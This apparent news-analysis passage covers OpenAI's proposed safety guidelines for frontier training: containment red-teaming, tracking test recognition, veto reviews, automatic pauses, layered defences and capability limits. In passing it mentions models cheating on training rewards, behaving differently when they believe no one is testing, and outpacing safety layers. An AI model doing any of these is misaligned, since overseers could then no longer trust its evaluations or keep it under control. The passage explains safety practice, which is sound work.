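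The guidelines draw on all the approaches to misalignment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating during training, which treats misalignment as a defect they can remove. They should also attack their own containment to find gaps, as they would if the model were an adversary, track how often models recognise a test, and set thresholds that would block a run. An analyst could use the rate of test recognition to judge how far to trust a figure like AISI's 8 percent, though it wouldn't show what a model does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

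Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

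By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It relies most on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, and more on alignment as the model gets wider access. It describes these as layers, so that if one fails the others can still prevent or limit harm. As with a nuclear plant's cooling trains, the layers help less if one cause can defeat several of them. A model more capable than its developers realised might be such a cause.

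On 1 December InfoCom reported that Altman and Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. Unlike a design basis threat, an enforced capability limit would keep the potential adversary from becoming stronger than the defence was built to handle.

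The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours measuring capability by combining perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text) with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without its score changing. OpenAI has published its models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
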